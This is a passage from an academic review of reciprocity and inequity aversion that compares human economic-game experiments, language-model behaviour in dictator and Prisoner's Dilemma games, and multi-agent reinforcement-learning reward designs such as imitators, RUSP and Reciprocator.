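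These experiments show that a single pair of weights on payoffs leaves out much of what determines how people treat those who can't retaliate. They don't show that people are indifferent to them. An artificial agent that maximised the Fehr–Schmidt utility would treat them more dependably than people do, because it would look up the consequences of its choices and ignore irrelevant alternatives.

### The dispute over the evidence for inequity aversion

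Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's work as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. They said the data did not support the claims made for inequity aversion.

The dispute had begun several years earlier with a pamphlet by Shaked. According to Fehr and Schmidt, one of his accusations rested on an error in his own analysis, perhaps because a misprint in their paper had confused him. The statement of one proposition had "<" where the proof correctly had "≤". Binmore and Shaked withdrew that charge and another, but continued to dispute how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen values for the weights α and β. They complained that Fehr and Schmidt had failed to estimate the weights from ultimatum games and then use those same weights to explain behaviour in four other games.

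Calibration matters because the formula can fit almost any result if economists choose new weights for each game. Ultimatum games are poor for estimating β, since a generous offer may come from guilt or fear of rejection. A stronger test would estimate β from dictator games and then use it to predict behaviour in a different game.

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defended Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique "deeply flawed". In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had challenged their factual claims. The disagreement is about how well the formula describes people, so it makes human cooperation weaker evidence that fixed weights are enough. It doesn't undermine the formula's use as a training reward, because there the designer chooses the weights.

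### When one side can punish more strongly

The ultimatum game lets only one player punish, but other experiments let both players punish and make one of them better at it. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong and weak players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an option to punish. They suspected that earlier studies found punishment harmful because those studies gave all players equal power.

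Punishment did not promote cooperation even when players had unequal power. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made them more likely to defect and punish back. This supports keeping separate fines out of a two-player game, where a player can already respond to defection by defecting. It is weaker evidence about players who cannot respond, because even the weak players could cooperate, defect and punish.

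The results were more favourable in groups. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) starts from Axelrod's suggestion that a few very powerful actors can establish a pattern of behaviour by punishing, even if nobody else does. The researchers used a public goods game in which some players' punishments were more effective than others'. After controlling for the average strength of punishment, they found that unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones.

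The stronger punishers contributed about as much to the group as the weaker ones did, but they punished more and earned more. In an earlier working paper, Nikiforakis and colleagues had reported that strong players contributed less, so the published result is only weak evidence that people with more power refrain from free-riding. The weaker players could also still punish the stronger ones. Reciprocity may survive a moderate imbalance of power, but these results don't show what happens when one side has no power.

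### Language models as dictators

Language models often give a powerless receiver more than people do. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to divide 100 units of money with an anonymous receiver. The model gave away 46.4% on average when it had no instruction about its character.

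*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open models in games including the ultimatum and dictator games. The human average for giving in the dictator game is 28%, and no model's average was within five percentage points of that. In the ultimatum game, only one model matched the human average of 40%. Offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and seven models averaged between 47% and 51%.

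Llama-3.1-8B was among them, offering 47% in the ultimatum game. It gave almost exactly the same share as dictator in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the receiver couldn't refuse. The prompts were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but this model shows little sign of the gap that fear of rejection creates between people's offers in the two games.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula to Google's Gemma and estimates its envy at 0.454 and its guilt at 0.542, whereas people usually show more envy than guilt. Under the formula, a dictator with a guilt weight above 0.5 would divide the money equally. The envy estimate is harder to interpret, because a receiver with that much envy should refuse offers below about 24%, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer.

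A model's generosity can also depend on the receiver's past behaviour. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models had 30 cents to share with a Person X, who had earlier made either a "Bayesian" judgement, based on statistics, or an "egalitarian" one. The median person gave the egalitarian 15 cents and the Bayesian nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always followed this pattern, while GPT-4o's median was 15 cents in both cases. Person X could do nothing in return, so Claude withheld money because of X's earlier judgement, as a reciprocator might, and not because of anything X could do next.

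In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players write their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model works out what each strategy would do. One example strategy shares only with receivers who would share if they were the dictator. The receiver is still powerless, but the dictator can see its strategy and respond to what it would have done as dictator.

### Last rounds, strangers and dominant players

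Players also cannot retaliate against a defection in the last round of a game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. For the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt described the payoffs in words, labelled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, listed all previous moves and stated the total number of rounds, so the models could tell which round was last.

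In the last round of the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 56.3% and 56.9% of the time, while people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at that point. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 56.2% over the whole game, but it cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and then never in the tenth. A model's average cooperation is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves once punishment is impossible.

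Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not have applied backward induction. Their cooperation was also highly conditional. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a co-player cooperated and 4.5% after it defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about 59% of its co-players had cooperated in the round before. It may therefore keep reciprocating even when it no longer has a selfish reason to. The frontier models in the study played each fixed opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

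Changing partners weakens retaliation too, because the player who suffers a defection may never meet the defector again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with shuffled partners. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. These steady rates could reflect a concern for others that doesn't depend on retaliation, but a model that ignored the change of partners would produce much the same figures. Phi, a small model from Microsoft, cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with shuffled partners.

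*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used a shared-resource game to compare groups of equal agents with groups in which a dominant agent had advantages in the order of play or in how much it could extract. Across eleven models, adding the dominant agent cut the survival rate by 64.9% on average and by up to 87.3%, so cooperation among equals did not predict cooperation under unequal power. The dominant agent may have taken too much, or the others may have rushed to take what they could before it did.

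### Memorised experiments and the wording of prompts

Language models were probably trained on text about all these games, so a generous answer might come from memory. The models didn't give 28%, the human average, in the dictator game, so simple recall of that average can't explain their results. But a model could still have learned that an even split is the expected answer.

Bin Tareaf tested whether language models answer from memory by changing the ultimatum game so that a receiver who refused got 40 points out of 100. To maximize its points, a receiver should then refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, placed its threshold there. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. People usually start refusing at around that level in the ordinary game, so the model seems to have recalled a human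 threshold instead of calculating its own. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

The same problem appeared in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs altered so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but still defected in the last round of 32% of games. Last-round defection that looks strategic in the standard game may therefore sometimes be a memorised pattern. These were all small models, and Bin Tareaf does not claim that the results hold for frontier systems.

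*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated more than people in three games and that its choices, too, stayed fairly steady when the payoffs changed. But it almost never cooperated after the other player had defected first.

Wording can matter more than incentives. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much models cooperated, even though it left the incentives unchanged. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

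Prompts also change how much models give in the dictator game. Llama gave an average of 49.1% when the prompt described it as a "generous" person and 22.1% when that one word was changed to "selfish". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of $5 to $15 and several equivalent wordings, and found that reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness. But newer models don't always follow an assigned character. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models, and found that proposers with "selfless" beliefs did not consistently keep 30% or less for themselves.

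The models in these games are not paid. Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate their ultimatum results with unpaid players, which is a reason to be careful when comparing models' choices over imaginary payoffs with the choices of paid people.

Experiments on Llama's internal features give some evidence that its generosity is more than a memorised number. Zhang and colleagues identified features that differed when Llama was asked to play generous and selfish characters, then changed their activity while the model answered a neutral prompt. Pushing the features in the generous direction moved Llama's gifts towards an even split, and pushing them the other way moved its gifts towards zero. The same changes affected other games, including the trust game, in which an investor sends money that the other player may or may not return. Llama's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% in one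 direction and fell to 2.8% in the other. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. The features therefore influence generosity across several games, but because the researchers found them through role-play, they may represent a role the model can adopt and drop.

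## Agents that make their concern for others conditional

A designer can combine reciprocity with a prosocial preference by making an agent's concern for a co-player depend on how that co-player has behaved. Suppose an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives its co-player's payoff a weight of 0.8 if the co-player has been cooperating and 0 if it has been defecting. The agent then behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it has a reason to cooperate with a cooperator, even one that can't retaliate.

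In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) argues that agents trained only among cooperators never meet a defector, so their designers can't predict how they will respond to one. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object that inequity-averse agents can limit the harm they cause but can't regulate selfish co-players. This objection fits agents that feel only guilt, but it is too strong for envious agents, which can fine others.

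### Matching a co-player's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. Innovators are ordinary selfish learners. Imitators receive the game's reward plus a term that penalises them for being more or less nice than the innovator:

−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

Niceness, N, is a running total of how an agent's recent actions affect others. Older actions lose 5% of their weight at each step, which lets an imitator forgive. In one version, the researchers wrote the measure by hand. An agent gains a point for removing waste in Cleanup and loses one for taking the other player's coin in Coins. In Harvest, it scores more for eating an apple with other apples nearby.

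The other version learns the measure. A network estimates V(s), the imitator's expected return when the innovator is in situation s, and Q(s, a), the imitator's expected return once the innovator has taken action a. The niceness of the action is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An imitator judges its own niceness by feeding its situations and actions into the same network. This works only if the imitator's actions affect the innovator in the same way that the innovator's would affect the imitator, so Eccles and colleagues say the method doesn't apply to asymmetric games.

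The penalty is zero whenever both agents are equally nice, even if both defect. Cooperation therefore has to come from the innovator, which learns that others copy its behaviour. In the five-player games, four imitators matched one innovator, so an innovator that cleaned the river could lead the other four to clean it too.

In Cleanup, these groups earned far more than groups of five selfish learners. The innovator periodically went to clean, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, groups overharvested early in training but later recovered. In two-player Coins, both versions beat selfish pairs but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT did better because it switches between two distinct policies, which makes its response easier for a learner to recognise.

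They also took an innovator that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together without imitators. Cleaning and total reward soon fell. The innovator needed the imitators' responses to keep cooperating and had not acquired any lasting concern for the group.

These experiments show that a selfish learner can get more reward by cooperating with imitators than by exploiting them. Contributions in Cleanup stayed fairly equal, so the innovator wasn't free-riding on the others. Eccles and colleagues did not test imitators against a constant defector or a co-player trained to exploit them. The reward implies that an imitator would stop cooperating with a constant defector, since defecting would raise its game reward and reduce its penalty.

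A cleverer exploiter could game the measure of niceness. The handwritten measure for Harvest ignores fines, so a player could eat only apples with plenty of neighbours, fine everyone else and still be rated perfectly nice. The designers also told all four imitators whom to match. If one selfish player cleaned and another didn't, the imitators would need a rule for responding to both. Morri and colleagues restricted Reciprocal Q-Augmentation to two players partly to avoid this problem, since a defection can then only come from the other player.

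### Training with uncertain friendships

Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), changes the agents' rewards only during training. Before each game, the training program sorts the agents into random groups, some with a single member. Agent i's reward becomes

Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is agent j's own payoff and Tᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives it. The weights are random, add up to 1 and are zero for agents outside the group. Each agent sees a noisy version of the weights and knows how noisy its own view is. When Baker tests the agents, each receives only its own payoff and sees this without noise.

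In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 2 points and gives its co-player 4. In a single round, the agent therefore gains by cooperating if the co-player's payoff has a weight above 1/3, whatever the co-player does. The two agents are in the same group in half of the training games, and the weight exceeds 1/3 in three quarters of those. An agent therefore has this reason to cooperate in 3/8 of games.

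An agent with a noisy view may not know whether it is in one of those games. Its co-player's cooperation suggests that the two belong to the same group, in which case helping the co-player will raise the agent's own reward. The agent therefore has a reason to cooperate in return.

Baker's tests support this explanation. When both agents saw the same noisy weights, neither could learn anything extra from the other's behaviour, and they ended up defecting. When they saw different but equally noisy weights, they cooperated with each other, but often with a constant defector too. Baker also cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that selfish players may cooperate for much of a game with a known last round if each suspects that the other likes cooperating.

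In the main test, ordinary selfish learners always ended up defecting, while agents trained with RUSP cooperated with copies of themselves. The RUSP agents also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This is direct evidence of some protection against exploitation, but Baker did not test the agents against a shaper or a new learner trained to exploit them.

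RUSP agents could also respond to what they had seen a player do to others. In groups of three, two agents played each round while the third watched. An agent that had only watched usually treated a constant defector and a constant cooperator differently when it met them. Agents had more trouble keeping track of an earlier partner. They cooperated more with a partner they knew than with a constant defector, but the gap reached 60% only in some runs.

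### Returning a co-player's influence

Zhou and colleagues' agent, Reciprocator, earns extra reward for returning the good or harm a co-player has done to it. It measures influence by comparing an action with what the player usually does:

influence of i on j = Qⱼ(i's actual action) − average Qⱼ over i's usual actions

Qⱼ is player j's expected return, and the other players' actions stay the same in both terms. The agent then keeps a balance, B:

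B(t) = B(t − 1) + co-player's influence on agent − agent's influence on co-player

Its extra reward at step t is

B(t − 1) × agent's influence on co-player

Suppose both players usually cooperate half the time, and only the current round's payoffs count. The agent cooperates and the co-player defects. The agent gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the co-player's influence is −1.5. The co-player gets 5 instead of an average of 3, so the agent's influence is +2. The balance falls to −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the co-player defects again, the agent can defect too, which lowers the co-player's payoff to 1. That is an influence of −2, so the agent receives an extra reward of (−3.5) × (−2) = 7. Cooperating would instead reduce its reward by 7.

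If the agent had exploited the co-player instead, the balance would be +3.5. Cooperating with a cooperative co-player in the next round would then earn an extra 5.25. The agent therefore has a reason to make up for its own defections as well as punish its co-player's.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, Reciprocator scored −1.03 against a naive learner, which scored −1.06. M-FOS, an opponent-shaping agent, exploited the naive learner heavily and scored −0.65, but it scored only −0.98 against Reciprocator, which lost little and scored −1.06. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with Reciprocator learned to favour its own coins, and both received positive rewards. Two Reciprocators playing Coins together averaged about 8 points per 32 steps.

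Lee and colleagues retested the method and found it less resistant to exploitation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, all eight rivals earned more than Reciprocator in their games against it. They also tested whether it could shape a naive learner. The released code passed in all eight runs, but a version built from the published formula failed in all eight, so the equations above may omit something that affects the results.

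### Powerless partners and invulnerable defectors

The table separates what the researchers measured from what the rewards imply.

| Agent | Selfish co-player | Cooperator that cannot retaliate | Defector the agent cannot hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Measured: selfish learners came to cooperate | Inferred: cooperates if the partner's actions count as nice | Inferred: copies the defection |
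| RUSP agent | Measured: defects more against a constant defector | Partly measured: defects less against a constant cooperator | Inferred: defects |
| Reciprocator | Measured: little exploitation in one study, more in another | Inferred from measured lapses: exploits a predictable partner | Inferred: behaves selfishly |

Some partners that can't retaliate still help the agent, like a player who cleans the river and has no way to stop. An imitator with a strong enough penalty would share that work, because leaving it all to the partner would make the imitator less nice. Other partners can't affect the agent at all, like the second player in Dictate apples. If an imitator learned its measure of niceness with such a partner, none of the partner's actions would change the imitator's return, so the network would score every action as zero, including the imitator's own. The penalty would then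 disappear, and the imitator would keep the apples.

The best direct evidence here comes from RUSP agents paired with a constant cooperator, which never punishes. But the agents had trained with co-players that could punish, and they had no way to detect that this one wouldn't.

Results from Baker's Oasis game are less encouraging about how these agents treat a weaker party. Three agents need food to survive, but there is enough for only two. They can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns after 100 steps. Agents trained with RUSP died less often overall than selfish agents, but in some versions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths. The other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food. Although the excluded agent could still fight back and so was not powerless, the result shows that two agents can cooperate at the expense of a third they outnumber.

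Because Reciprocator compares behaviour with what is usual, a partner's cooperation has no measured influence if the partner always cooperates. When Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocator with a naive learner, the extra reward faded once the learner cooperated predictably, and Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, which helped restore the extra reward and bring Reciprocator back to cooperation. A partner that couldn't retaliate could not help restore cooperation in this way. Harming such a partner would still reduce Reciprocator's extra reward at first, but this effect would fade as exploitation became Reciprocator's usual behaviour.

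If a partner can't affect Reciprocator at all, Reciprocator's balance depends only on its own actions. Giving the partner something makes the balance negative, and the formula then rewards Reciprocator for doing harm, so the formula gives it no steady reason to share.

Reciprocator has no influence over a defector it can't hurt, so it gets no extra reward. With only its ordinary selfish reward left, it would stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma but wouldn't give up any of that reward to punish the defector. An imitator would keep matching the defector's behaviour even if this had no effect on the defector, which in Cleanup could mean leaving the river dirty for everyone else. None of these agents could deter such a defector, as the bounded-punishment calculation implies, but they could limit their own losses.

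### Objections and replies

An agent that misjudges what a co-player did may punish a cooperator or reward a defector. Eccles and colleagues reply that some actions, such as driving a car without a catalytic converter, harm others whatever else the players are doing. In Coins, their network gave taking the imitator's coin an average score of −0.35 and harmless actions scores close to zero. This result shows that the network can identify an immediate harm, but it is weaker evidence that the network can judge actions whose effects arrive much later. The imitator also needs access to the innovator's situation and actions. Eccles and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that people infer such things about one another, and they leave building agents that can do the same to later work.

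A co-player could also manipulate Reciprocator by making bad behaviour seem normal. Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating usual behaviour from several earlier batches of games, so that one change in policy doesn't immediately reset the standard. But the agent stored only one to five batches, depending on the experiment, so a patient defector could wait for the standard to change.

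Baker's agents learn how to respond during training, so they don't need a handwritten or separately learned measure of kindness. Their mixed success at tracking an earlier partner shows that this training doesn't guarantee good judgement.

Conditional concern can also lead to cycles of mutual punishment. Zhou and colleagues note that one offence could lead to endless retaliation, so they subtract the agent's own influence from the balance to let a punishment offset the offence. This correction doesn't prevent the cycles of cooperation and exploitation that they observed with the naive learner. They suggest that future versions adjust the strength of the extra reward during learning.

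Eccles and colleagues rely on imitators starting out nice and gradually forgetting offences. But two imitators that both defect already match, so the penalty for not matching alone gives neither a reason to start cooperating again. Baker acknowledges that reciprocating agents may never recover from a mistake, and that safe choices are harder to guarantee from them than from purely cooperative agents. He offers no specific remedy, but argues that agents need experience of conflict because they will meet uncooperative people and programs.

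All three methods may also depend on settings chosen for particular games. Eccles and colleagues tuned the weight on matching separately for each game, from 0.02 to 3. They say their learned measure of niceness requires no prior knowledge of what counts as cooperation, and in Cleanup it came close to the handwritten version, but designers still have to choose how much weight to give it. Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins, and they concede that weights chosen by hand can poorly balance shaping a co-player against earning points now.

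Baker has a stronger reply, because every game used the same method of drawing random groups and weights. But the best level of noise varied. The noise level mattered in the Prisoner's Dilemma and made no important difference in Cleanup or Harvest, where RUSP also produced high group rewards. Tracking reputations required more practice against earlier versions of the agents, and learning to form alliances in Oasis took millions of games. Baker later found that reputations emerged more reliably when training included antisocial preferences, which reward agents for lowering one another's payoffs.
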